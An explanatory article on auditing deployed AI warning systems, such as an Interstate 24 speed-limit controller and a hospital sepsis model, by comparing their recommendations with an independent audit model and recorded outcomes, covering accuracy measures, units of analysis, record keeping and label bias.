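# Auditing a deployed AI system with an independent predictive model and later outcomes

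## What this audit compares, and the measures it uses

Many AI systems in daily use are meant to prevent harm, such as hospital monitors that raise an alarm when a patient seems about to deteriorate, or road controllers that lower the speed limit when traffic looks dangerous. Regulators, hospitals that bought such a system, and outside researchers need to check it but often cannot see its code or training data. They can still audit it by collecting its recommendation in each case, training a second model to predict the harm from the data available at the time, and comparing the recommendations and predictions with what later happened.

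The deployed system is the AI in use that is being audited. A recommendation is its output for one case, such as a warning, a score or a proposed speed limit. The audit model is the auditor's own model, and the outcome is the event of interest, such as a crash. The outcome appears in the data only as a label, a recorded value that stands for the event. Some labels, called proxy labels, measure something related to the event rather than the event itself.

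*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a deployed AI system that sets variable speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 south of Nashville, Tennessee. Its controller was trained by trial and error to maximize a reward, and it uses readings from radar sensors roughly 0.3 miles apart. The recommendation is a speed limit, and an auditor might choose a crash within the next hour as the outcome. The radar feed runs independently of the controller, so an auditor who obtained the feed could train an audit model on the same readings that the controller receives.

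### Why the audit needs a model as well as outcomes

The table below uses invented data. A system monitors a road and issues 600 warnings across 10,000 cases, where each case is one hour on one stretch of the road. Crashes occur in 100 cases. The audit model estimates the probability of a crash in each case, and the auditor marks the 600 riskiest cases as "high" to match the number of warnings.

| Deployed system | Audit model | Cases | Average predicted risk | Crashes | Share with a crash |
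|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | High | 400 | 16% | 72 | 18% |
| Warning | Low | 200 | 0.5% | 2 | 1% |
| No warning | High | 200 | 12% | 16 | 8% |
| No warning | Low | 9,200 | 0.12% | 10 | 0.11% |
| All cases | | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

The deployed system gave no warning before 26 crashes. The recommendations and outcomes alone don't show how many of these could have been foreseen. No system could have warned of a burst tyre, for example, because it leaves no trace in the radar data an hour beforehand. But 16 of the crashes fell in just 200 hours that the audit model had rated as dangerous, using only data that existed at the time. Those crashes were to some degree foreseeable, and the deployed system missed them. The other ten were scattered over 9,200 hours that both models had rated as safe. They count for much less against the system, though a better audit model might have foreseen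 some of them too, so the audit gives only a minimum for how much could have been foreseen.

The two models disagree about 400 hours, and the auditor needs the outcomes to tell which model was wrong. Crashes occurred in 8% of the 200 hours when the audit model predicted danger but the system gave no warning. That is eight times the average, so the danger was real. The audit model had predicted 12%, however, so the absence of a warning may have reflected some information that the audit model lacked. With 24 crashes expected and 16 observed, the difference could also be due to chance. In the 200 hours when only the system predicted danger, crashes were no more common than on the road in general. Those warnings look wasted, unless they served some purpose other than preventing crashes, or drivers avoided crashes by slowing down in response.

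### The measures

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of outcomes that the system warned of, here 74 of 100 crashes, or 74%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were followed by the outcome, here 74 of 600, or about 12%.

So no crash followed 88% of the warnings. This sounds like a broken system, and it isn't one. An hour with a warning was about 45 times as likely to contain a crash as an hour without (12.3% against 0.28%). The low figure comes mostly from the rarity of crashes. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of uneventful cases that drew a warning (526 of 9,900 here, or 5.3%). Then

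$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With the same *s* and *f* but a base rate of 20%, as on a ward of very sick patients, the value would be 78%. At a base rate of 1%, if a system catches 74 crashes, more than half of its alarms are correct only if it raises fewer than 74 false alarms in 9,900 uneventful hours, a false-alarm rate below 0.75%. Few useful warning systems have a rate close to that low. We therefore can't judge much about a system from the complaint that "nine alarms in ten are false" without knowing the base rate.

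Whether seven false warnings for each true one is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated.

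Sensitivity and positive predictive value both need a yes-or-no warning. Many systems put out a score instead, and then the auditor also wants to know how well the score ranks cases, whatever the cut-off. This is discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It has a simpler reading: pick at random one case with the outcome and one without, and the AUC is the chance that the first has the higher score. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ovarian model reached 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 new patients. A plain warning counts as a score with two values, with ties counting half, and the invented road system then gets 0.84 against 0.91 for the audit model's two bands. (Comparing the audit model's full range of probabilities with a yes-or-no warning would be unfair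 to the system, which may have had a finer score inside it.)

The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. Some researchers advise against using it when the outcome is rare, because a model can have a high AUC and a poor positive predictive value, as it does here (0.84 and 12%). Given what the AUC measures, Van Calster and colleagues argue that this does not make it misleading, and that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

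Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the audit model's 600 high-risk hours, the average prediction was 14.7% and crashes occurred in 14.7% of them, so the model is well calibrated at that level of risk. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would appear to be at negligible risk.

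Averages can also hide bad calibration. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The observed number of deaths was within about 1% of the predicted number. Yet the model overestimated the risk when it predicted a risk above 20%, and warning systems deal mostly with such high-risk cases. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smoothed curve of observed against predicted risk over the whole range, because a few grouped points can hide the error. Calibration doesn't apply directly to a system that outputs only an alarm or a speed limit, but the auditor needs it for the audit model, whose probabilities are meant to show how much risk was foreseeable.

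### How it differs from a benchmark, a query test and a trial

A benchmark test scores a model on a fixed set of past cases, normally before anyone uses it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that this gives a narrow view of a system in use, because conditions change, users adjust their behaviour in response to the output, and the fault may lie in the data pipeline around the model. Manufacturers can also design a product to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. An audit against outcomes evaluates the recommendations the system actually issued, including any based on data from dirty sensors. However, the auditor has to wait for the outcomes, and some are never recorded.

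An auditor with query access can choose the system's inputs and observe how the output changes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, and argue that auditors should have at least this much access. Query access complements a log of past recommendations by letting the auditor try extreme situations that have not yet arisen and attribute the response firmly to the system. But a query test by itself shows only how the system responds. For example, it can show that the controller lowers the speed limit by 10 miles an hour when the auditor doubles the traffic density. Only outcomes can show whether dense traffic on that road leads to crashes. Query access to a system wired to roadside radar may also be hard to get, whereas an operator can usually hand over logs.

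A trial tests whether using the system does any good. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) draws on one such experiment, in which Imai and colleagues tested the effect of showing judges a risk score from 1 to 6 before they decided on bail. That effect depends on how judges respond as well as on the score's accuracy. A judge may ignore an accurate score, or follow a false alarm and detain someone who would have come to court. The 2026 paper's simulations account for both possibilities by having judges respond more strongly to alerts from a more precise model and by counting needless detention as a harm. An accuracy audit involves no such experiment, and Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model should guide decisions.

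### Where the practice comes from

Bank supervisors were early to include rival models in their guidance. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a letter on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's text of the guidance (2024) calls for both "benchmarking", which compares a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models, and "outcomes analysis", which compares outputs with what happened. The three-way comparison rests on the guidance's caution that a gap between model and benchmark should be investigated but does not prove the model wrong, since the benchmark is itself "an alternative prediction". The guidance also warns that close agreement can give false comfort. A later Federal Reserve letter, SR 15-18, which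 U.S. Bank quotes in a presentation, calls such rivals "challenger models".

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with the letter SR 26-2. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps outcomes analysis and still mentions benchmarking to other models, which it says may be more practical than examining a model's theory. It also calls for outcomes analysis of vendors' products, including those whose code the bank never sees. But it sets no enforceable standards and has no counterpart to the 2011 caution about benchmarks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, notes that generative and agentic AI fall outside the guidance and that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI.

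The practice of checking someone else's score against new patients comes from medicine. Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model, exactly as its makers specified it, to data that played no part in its development, and measuring how accurate its predictions are. The practice was well established by 2010. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, found 78 articles to review from that year's core clinical journals. *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules* counts a validation as independent only if none of its authors developed the score or had ever published with those who did, and no other conflict of interest is found. Such work can challenge official advice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes how Collins and Altman tested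 two heart disease scores, QRISK2 and Framingham. They found that Framingham, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended at the time, was systematically miscalibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

Economists have combined the three parts to study human decisions instead of a deployed system's. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) did the same for emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on part of the records from 246,265 visits to one hospital, using only what the doctors could have known at the time, and applied it to the rest.

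Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved. But when they used the model to sort the tested patients by predicted risk, testing the lowest-risk fifth cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved. Among the patients whom doctors did not test, the model's predictions taken at face value implied about ten times as many positive tests as the doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. Part of the reason for the high predictions was that the doctors had seen electrocardiograms and the model had not. Adding these lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had one. They therefore used the model only to pick out groups where the doctors might have erred, and used outcomes to check whether they had. In the riskiest untested group, 15.6% died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days, compared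 with a clinical threshold of 2% for considering a test. This result does not require a good model, because a weak one would have found fewer such groups, but the cardiac events in any group it did find would still have occurred.

An auditor of an AI system has one advantage over the economists. Nobody can list everything a doctor noticed about a patient, but an AI system's inputs are finite and its operator can log them. An auditor who obtains the complete log can give the audit model every input the deployed system had. If the log is missing some inputs, the auditor faces the same problem as the economists, and a disagreement between the two models may only reflect information that the audit model lacked.

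## Stating the claim to be tested and collecting the records

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, recommend first stating the claim about the system and then asking what evidence would support it. Auditors may be tempted to compute whatever the operator's logs allow, but operators usually keep those logs for their own purposes, long before anyone proposes an audit. People make four main claims about warning systems, and each needs different evidence.

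### Four claims

One claim an auditor can test is that the system ranks cases by risk. The test needs a score and a label for each case, and the scale of the score doesn't matter. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model runs inside hospitals' patient-record software and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An auditor can check whether patients who later developed sepsis had higher scores, even though the scores aren't probabilities.

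An operator may also claim that the system warns whenever the risk is above a certain level. Nobody can test this until someone names the level, which should follow from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the risk in a case, *B* the benefit of a warning when the outcome is coming, and *H* the harm of a false one. A warning is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{B}$$

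If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Reasonable people disagree about the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for the ovarian tumour model ranging from 5%, which allows up to 19 needless operations for each malignant tumour, to 40%, which allows up to three needless operations for every two malignant tumours.

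The system can violate this claim even if the average risk among its warnings is above 10%. On the invented road described earlier, a crash followed 12% of all warnings but only 1% of the 200 warnings that the audit model picked out. Those 200 warnings contradict the claim. The 200 hours in which only the audit model predicted danger are consistent with it, because their crash rate was 8%, below the 10% threshold. If the stated threshold were 5%, those hours would contradict the claim too.

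An auditor can test the third claim, that the system's probabilities are correct, only if the system outputs probabilities. An auditor could convert the Epic score into a probability by finding how often sepsis followed each score, but that would test the conversion instead of the product. Correct probabilities also don't guarantee good ranking. A system that gave every hour on the invented road a 1% risk would be right on average but useless for deciding when to warn.

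Testing the claim that using the system reduces harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and evidence of accuracy can't replace that comparison. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* reports preliminary figures for Interstate 24 in which the crash rate fell by 26% from one year to the next and the rate of secondary crashes fell by 50%. A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the system's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two years, such as the weather or policing.

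### The unit of analysis

The auditor has to decide what counts as one case, such as a patient, a patient-hour, or five minutes on one stretch of road. *Developing transferable real-time crash prediction models for highly imbalanced data*, a thesis on Britain's M1 motorway, uses five-minute cases. In its 2017 data, 257 cases include a crash and 10 million don't, so a system that never warned of a crash would be right in 99.997% of them. *A new spatiotemporal convolutional neural network model for short-term crash prediction* uses longer, half-hour cases on the same motorway in 2019, and over 99.99% of them still contain no crash.

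Merging the 2017 cases into hour-long cases would raise the base rate about twelvefold, to roughly one in 3,200, still far below the invented road's 1%. At the invented system's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, only about one warning in 230 on such a motorway would precede a crash.

The length of the label's time window also matters. Suppose an auditor checks every five minutes whether a crash follows within the hour. Each crash then makes 12 cases positive. If a system warns only once, 40 minutes before a crash, its sensitivity is 100% when the auditor counts crashes and 8% when the auditor counts cases, because it flagged one of the 12.

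Tuttle and colleagues measured how large the effect can be in practice. They collected the Epic model's scores, produced every 15 minutes, for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. For each stay, they first kept only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. Then, for each hour of each stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

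| | One score per stay | Hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay method uses knowledge of the future, because nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. It also discards any false alert that a sepsis patient set off before those hours. Patients without sepsis typically left within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert.

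The hour-by-hour AUC may understate the model's skill, because it averages separate AUCs for each hour after admission and so leaves out any ability to tell the risky early hours from the safer later ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 stays in four other health systems, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay. Tuttle and colleagues give the study's range per prediction as 0.75 to 0.85, a much smaller drop than in Boston.

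The per-stay method can also understate a model's performance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied another sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis had longer records than sepsis patients had before onset, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. When Do and colleagues matched the lengths of the records, the AUC based on peak scores rose by 0.08. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to a published per-stay figure.

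The best unit to count is usually the one somebody acts on. Nurses respond to alerts, so a hospital that wants to know how much of their time will be wasted should count alerts. Reporting alerts per patient-hour also helps, since staff can judge that figure directly. At the threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases in Berlin, patients who never developed sepsis set off 0.55 alerts per patient-hour, or 0.14 if each alert silenced further alerts for four hours.

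### When operational records can support a claim

Lin and colleagues take their examples from automated driving in the United States. California required firms testing automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a human took over. A federal order requires firms to report certain crashes. Both sets of records help regulators spot problems, but Lin and colleagues argue that neither can show by itself which firm's cars are safer.

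Lin and colleagues describe five ways that records of self-driving cars can fail to match a claim about safety. First, the recorded event may not measure safety. For example, a cautious firm might tell its drivers to take over early, and so report more disengagements. Second, the records may lack a measure of exposure, as the federal crash counts lack miles driven. Third, firms may drive in different places and conditions. Fourth, firms may differ in how much they learn about their crashes, and several reports may describe the same crash. Fifth, the firm that holds the data may choose which events to count and what to compare them with. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to settle all five points in a written document they call an evaluation contract. Their paper makes an argument but reports no measurements of its own, and the contract is still only a concept.

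Comparing a deployed system with an audit model on the same cases removes the problems of exposure and driving conditions, because the traffic and places are the same for both. The other problems remain. For example, if nurses test for sepsis more often after an alarm, the hospital will record more sepsis among the patients the system flagged, and the system will look better than it is.

### The records to collect

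The auditor needs six things for every decision, including the decisions not to warn, and a time for each of them.

| Record | Example from Interstate 24 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Radar speeds averaged over 90 seconds, with gaps filled by interpolation | The audit model may learn from cleaner data than the system had |
| Raw output | The speed limit that the AI chose | The auditor can't separate the AI's errors from those of the rules around it |
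| Overrides | The limit after each safety rule, and any cap set by staff | The AI gets credit or blame for other people's decisions |
| Software version | One of 16 releases by December 2024 | The audit mixes several systems |
| Action taken | The limit on the sign | The auditor can't tell what drivers responded to |
| Outcome | A crash, with the time it happened and the time of the report | The jam that a crash caused may look like an advance sign of it |

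Overrides are easy to underestimate. The developers of the Interstate 24 system state that the AI's decisions controlled the signs "up to 98%" of the time, but that figure leaves out signs where the legal maximum is below 70 miles an hour. Over all signs and six months, the AI set 81.3% of the westbound limits and 87.4% of the eastbound ones, and safety rules set the rest. Even excluding the signs with lower legal maximums, the rules changed about one in seven eastbound limits at peak hours. An auditor who has only the posted limits can judge the AI and its rules together, but not the AI alone. Judging them together may be enough to test the operator's claim. The developers have published a fuller log for one morning peak, with the inputs and output of each step.

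Times need as much care, because an event may be recorded well after it happens. On Interstate 24, reports of unusual congestion, often due to a crash, entered the traffic centre's database an average of more than nine minutes after the congestion began. If each case covers five minutes, an auditor who used the report time as the crash time would place the crash about two cases too late. The audit model would then seem to predict crashes while using data on the queues they had already caused.

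In a hospital, the auditor also needs to know whether staff saw each alert. Nobody saw the Epic model's scores during the Boston study, but in live use staff can often mute alerts for a while. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. If the log omits muting, the auditor will blame the model for alerts that muting suppressed.

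Ordinary software logs may hold little of what an audit needs. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 340 logging statements from 85 machine-learning projects. They found that 73.2% recorded no metric, and most of these were debugging messages. The projects were public code, and operators of safety systems may keep better logs.

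### When the auditor can't get all the records

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) shows how missing records limit an audit. She audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. TalentClue's owner did not disclose the platform's matching method or any fairness tests to the auditor or the agency. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms, the filters they used (which can include sex and age), the candidates the search left out, or the reasons for rejecting anyone. It also did not systematically record what employers did with the shortlists.

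The audit still found disparities. For jobs in the middle salary band, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. But Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts' choices each contributed. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. She could not establish whether the service had excluded them or someone had removed them from the dataset. She recommends that public agencies make access to documentation and operational data a condition of purchase. Settling this early also matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a system's operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody records them from the start.

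An auditor can still learn a good deal from outputs and outcomes alone. The Boston study needed little more than scores, times and diagnoses to measure ranking, false alerts and the effect of muting. Tuttle and colleagues added the patients' ages and found that the model falsely flagged 32% of sepsis-free stays among patients over 69 and under 1% among those below 34. An auditor can also build a crude model from times and places, such as one that predicts crashes from the hour, the weekday and the stretch of road. If the deployed system ranks cases no better than this crude model, its sensors have added nothing to its ranking. Without the inputs, the auditor mostly can't find out whether the system could have predicted the outcomes it missed.

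### Degrees of independence

An audit can be independent in some respects but not others. In medicine, independence depends only on the evaluators' ties to the developers. By that standard, the Boston study was independent and the Interstate 24 evaluation was not, because the system's developers carried it out.

External validation already requires separate data. Using separate sensors as well protects against faults that the system and the label share. If a radar unit misses a queue, the system won't warn of it, and a label taken from the same radar will wrongly show that no warning was due. The Interstate 24 developers avoided this in part of their evaluation by using roadside cameras. The Boston study had independent authors but a similar weakness, because it used the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used to develop the model. Any sepsis that the definition overlooks would be missing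 from both the development labels and the study's labels.

Separate funding keeps the vendor from paying for a favourable result, but any funder can limit what the audit examines. The Barcelona audit was part of a European Union research project, and the funding conditions restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell did not assess the system's reliability.

Auditors often need data that only the operator has, which makes it harder for them to stay independent. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo, a robotaxi company, over 7.14 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. Waymo was involved in the study, which depended on mileage data that public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues would let operators take part in such work, but ask them to disclose their methods and let others replicate the result. For a road system, an auditor can rely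 less on the operator by taking only the logs from it and getting the crash data from police or national accident records.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the outcomes

An auditor who has seen the Boston results can report an AUC of 0.86 or 0.62 and defend either choice. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example from social media. A model was right almost 100% of the time when predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but explained only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of reposts from the same data. The first task is easier than it sounds because very few posts get that many reposts.

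Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans twice. Before training a model, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the inputs, the measures of success and the simpler models they will compare it with. Before testing it, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already seen the test data. For an audit, the first document should also specify the claim, the unit of analysis, the label's time horizon, any warning threshold, and how to handle muted alerts and missing records.

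Most audits look back at events that have already happened, so somebody has to keep the outcomes from the auditor until the plan is final. The operator or a third party can hold them. When Hofman and colleagues tried out their scheme on six doctoral students, they instead shuffled the outcomes in the data the students saw beforehand. Shuffling would also let an auditor see how rare crashes are and how many labels are missing, without learning which hours had the crashes.

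People can register a plan and still not follow it. Three of the six students, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test, described steps that involved going back to the test data. A public plan at least lets readers see such changes, but it can't fix an audit whose label was a poor proxy for the outcome from the start.

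## Choosing the outcome that counts as ground truth

An auditor has to compare a system's warnings with a record of crashes rather than the crashes themselves, and the choice of record can change the audit's result. On a motorway, the options might include police reports, the traffic centre's incident log, and speeds from radar or video. The chosen record, often called "ground truth", is also a measurement and has its own errors.

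### What makes a good label

A label should be close to the harm. A crash is the harm itself, whereas slow traffic only occasionally leads to a crash. The label should also be complete, so that most real events leave a record. An auditor may have to wait a year to learn whether a patient died within a year, and a record may carry a later time than the event. If the event is rare, the auditor may have too few cases to support a firm conclusion, as in a comparison based on four crashes. The label should also be independent of the deployed system, so that neither its sensors nor its warnings affect which events enter the record.

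These properties pull against each other, and no label for the AI-set speed limits on Interstate 24 does well on all of them.

| Label | Closeness to the harm | Completeness | Delay | Frequency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in the traffic centre's log | The harm itself | The log held 337 of 546 unusual slowdowns | Over nine minutes on average | About 42 a month | Partial: some staff use the signs to find incidents |
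| Unusual slowdown, marked by hand on radar plots | A hazard, often due to a crash | Lacks whatever the radar missed | Under a minute | 546 in under six months | Poor: the same radar feeds the controller |
| Traffic below 30 mph, by radar | A hazard | Lacks brief slowdowns | 30-second averages | Most weekday mornings | Poor, for the same reason |
| Traffic below 30 mph, by camera | A hazard | Detailed, but on only four of 17 miles | 4-second steps | Most weekday mornings | Good |

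### Slow traffic as the label on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* evaluates the system's warnings mainly by whether traffic was slow past the sign. A warning is a sign showing 30 mph, the lowest limit the system can post. A warning is needed if a vehicle drops below 30 mph before the next sign, about half a mile on, and false if the vehicle stays above 40 mph the whole way. The developers computed the paths of virtual vehicles, one every 15 seconds in each lane, using speeds measured on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 along a stretch with seven signs. At the usual crash rate, that sample would probably have contained no more than one or two crashes, too few to serve as the label.

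The definition's treatment of some awkward cases affects the score. If a sign shows 50 mph and traffic ahead has nearly stopped, the result is scored as a miss even though the system lowered the limit. If a sign shows 30 mph and the slowest point ahead is 35 mph, the warning counts as neither needed nor false. An auditor could move the two cut-offs by 5 mph to see how much the results depend on them. The label also gives a daily morning queue the same weight as an unexpected sudden stop, which is presumably more dangerous.

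The developers ran the evaluation with speed data from two sources, the roadside radar that also feeds the controller and a separate network of 276 cameras on tall poles.

| Controller | Its input | Data used to judge it | Needed warnings given | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| AI | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rule-based controller | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
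| AI | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The figures judged by radar come from an approximate method, so part of the gap between the first two rows may be due to the calculation. Even so, the gap is large. The AI missed 2.0% of needed warnings according to the radar and 11.4% according to the cameras, nearly six times as many. (The developers' false warning rate is a share of all warnings, unlike the false-alarm rate used earlier.)

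The share of false warnings fell to a fifth after the change of label, so the change did not simply make the system look worse. Both effects probably have the same cause. The radar units stand about 0.3 miles apart and report 30-second averages, while the camera data show speeds every 4 seconds and every 0.02 miles. A short wave of braking can pass between two radar units or disappear in the average. The radar label then records no miss if the controller failed to warn of the wave, and a false warning if it did warn.

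The developers attribute the gap to the coarseness of the radar data. But the cameras are both finer than the radar and independent of the controller, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. An auditor could separate them by averaging the camera speeds over 30 seconds at the positions of the radar units and judging the system again with those averages. If the success rate rose to about 98%, coarseness would explain the gap. If it stayed near 89%, the more likely explanation would be errors that the controller and the radar label share.

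The same doubt applies to the last row of the table. When the developers gave the AI camera data, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0%, and they attributed the increase to better input. But they also judged the AI against that camera data, so any slowdown the cameras missed was missing from both the input and the label, and the true benefit may be smaller.

### How recording errors distort an audit

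The traffic centre's log has a different weakness, which is that it omits many slowdowns. Between January and June 2024 the developers found 546 unusual slowdowns on their radar plots, and only 337 of them (62%) were logged. Whether this harms an audit depends on which slowdowns are missing.

Let *p* be the true risk in a group of cases, *s* the chance that a real event enters the record, and *f* the chance that an uneventful case gets a record by mistake. Then

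$$\text{recorded rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The letters match those in the formula for positive predictive value because the structure is similar, but here *s* and *f* describe the record-keeping rather than the warning system.

On a hypothetical road, the true risk of a crash is 2% in every hour. The warning system there is useless because it issues warnings at random, in 2,000 of 20,000 hours. Staff watch the road more closely after a warning, so they record 90% of the crashes that follow one and 45% of the others. They never record a crash that didn't happen.

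| | Hours | True crashes | Recorded crashes | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2,000 | 40 | 36 | 1.8% |
| No warning | 18,000 | 360 | 162 | 0.9% |

The system seems to have found hours with double the risk. Its sensitivity also appears to be 18% (36 of 198 recorded crashes), when it is 10% for real crashes. An audit model trained on these records might not expose the error. If the warnings followed some pattern in the radar data instead of being random, the model could learn it, rate those hours as twice as dangerous, and appear to confirm the system.

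An incomplete record can still support a comparison between two groups if it is equally incomplete for both, though it will understate the total risk. Suppose the true risk of a crash were 4% in hours after a warning and 1% in other hours, and staff recorded half of the crashes in each group. The recorded rates would be 2% and 0.5%, so the risk after a warning would still correctly appear four times as high.

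False records distort the recorded rates even when they are spread evenly. If 1% of uneventful hours also got a crash record by mistake, the recorded rates in the same example would be about 3.0% and 1.5%, and the fourfold difference would shrink to twofold. The distortion is worse for rarer outcomes. With a true risk of one in 1,000 and a false-record rate of one in 1,000, more than half of all records would be false, even if staff recorded 90% of the real events.

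The incident log for Interstate 24 may be more complete for incidents that the system detected than for those it missed. The signs often respond to a slowdown before traffic centre staff know about it, so some staff check the nearby cameras when a sign lowers its limit at an unusual time or place. This makes the incidents that the system detected more likely to be logged. The developers' before-and-after crash counts rely on the same log. An auditor could test for the problem by comparing the share of slowdowns logged in the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the share logged afterwards.

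In the extreme case, *s* is zero for cases handled in a certain way. A patient who is never tested can't have a positive result, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at later cardiac events among untested patients. Researchers call outcomes like these test results selective labels, and no formula can recover the missing ones from the record alone.

### Spending as a label for illness

Outcomes can also be recorded unevenly by race or income. The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recount in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* that the case involved widely used health insurance algorithms, which used spending on a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's health risk. Less money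 had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients, so the algorithms underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with similar white patients.

Illness was less likely to lead to recorded spending in one group than in the other. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two hypothetical groups are seriously ill, and that illness leads to high spending in 80% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second. The recorded rates would be 16% and 10%. A model that predicted spending perfectly would rate the second group as healthier, and an auditor who also used spending as the label would find the model accurate and well calibrated in both groups. The auditor would find the fault only by comparing the scores with another measure of illness.

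### Asking clinicians for the label

Lu and colleagues had to choose a proxy when they audited two models at Stanford's hospital and clinics. Both models estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, so that staff can discuss end-of-life care with the patient in good time. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, which also makes the sepsis model discussed earlier, and Stanford had built the other. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken a year or more, so Lu and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a certain period. The patient counted as a positive case if the clinician answered no.

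Lu and colleagues offered chocolates to clinicians in primary care and on the general wards to encourage them to label patients. In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians replied and labelled 344 of 386 patients. On the general wards, 18 of 22 doctors gave 413 of 545 requested labels. Two cancer specialists, both co-authors, labelled their own patients. Lu and colleagues then excluded many of these labels because they couldn't match them to a score and to the patient's details. They lost about a quarter of the hospital labels for the Epic index and 45% for Stanford's model.

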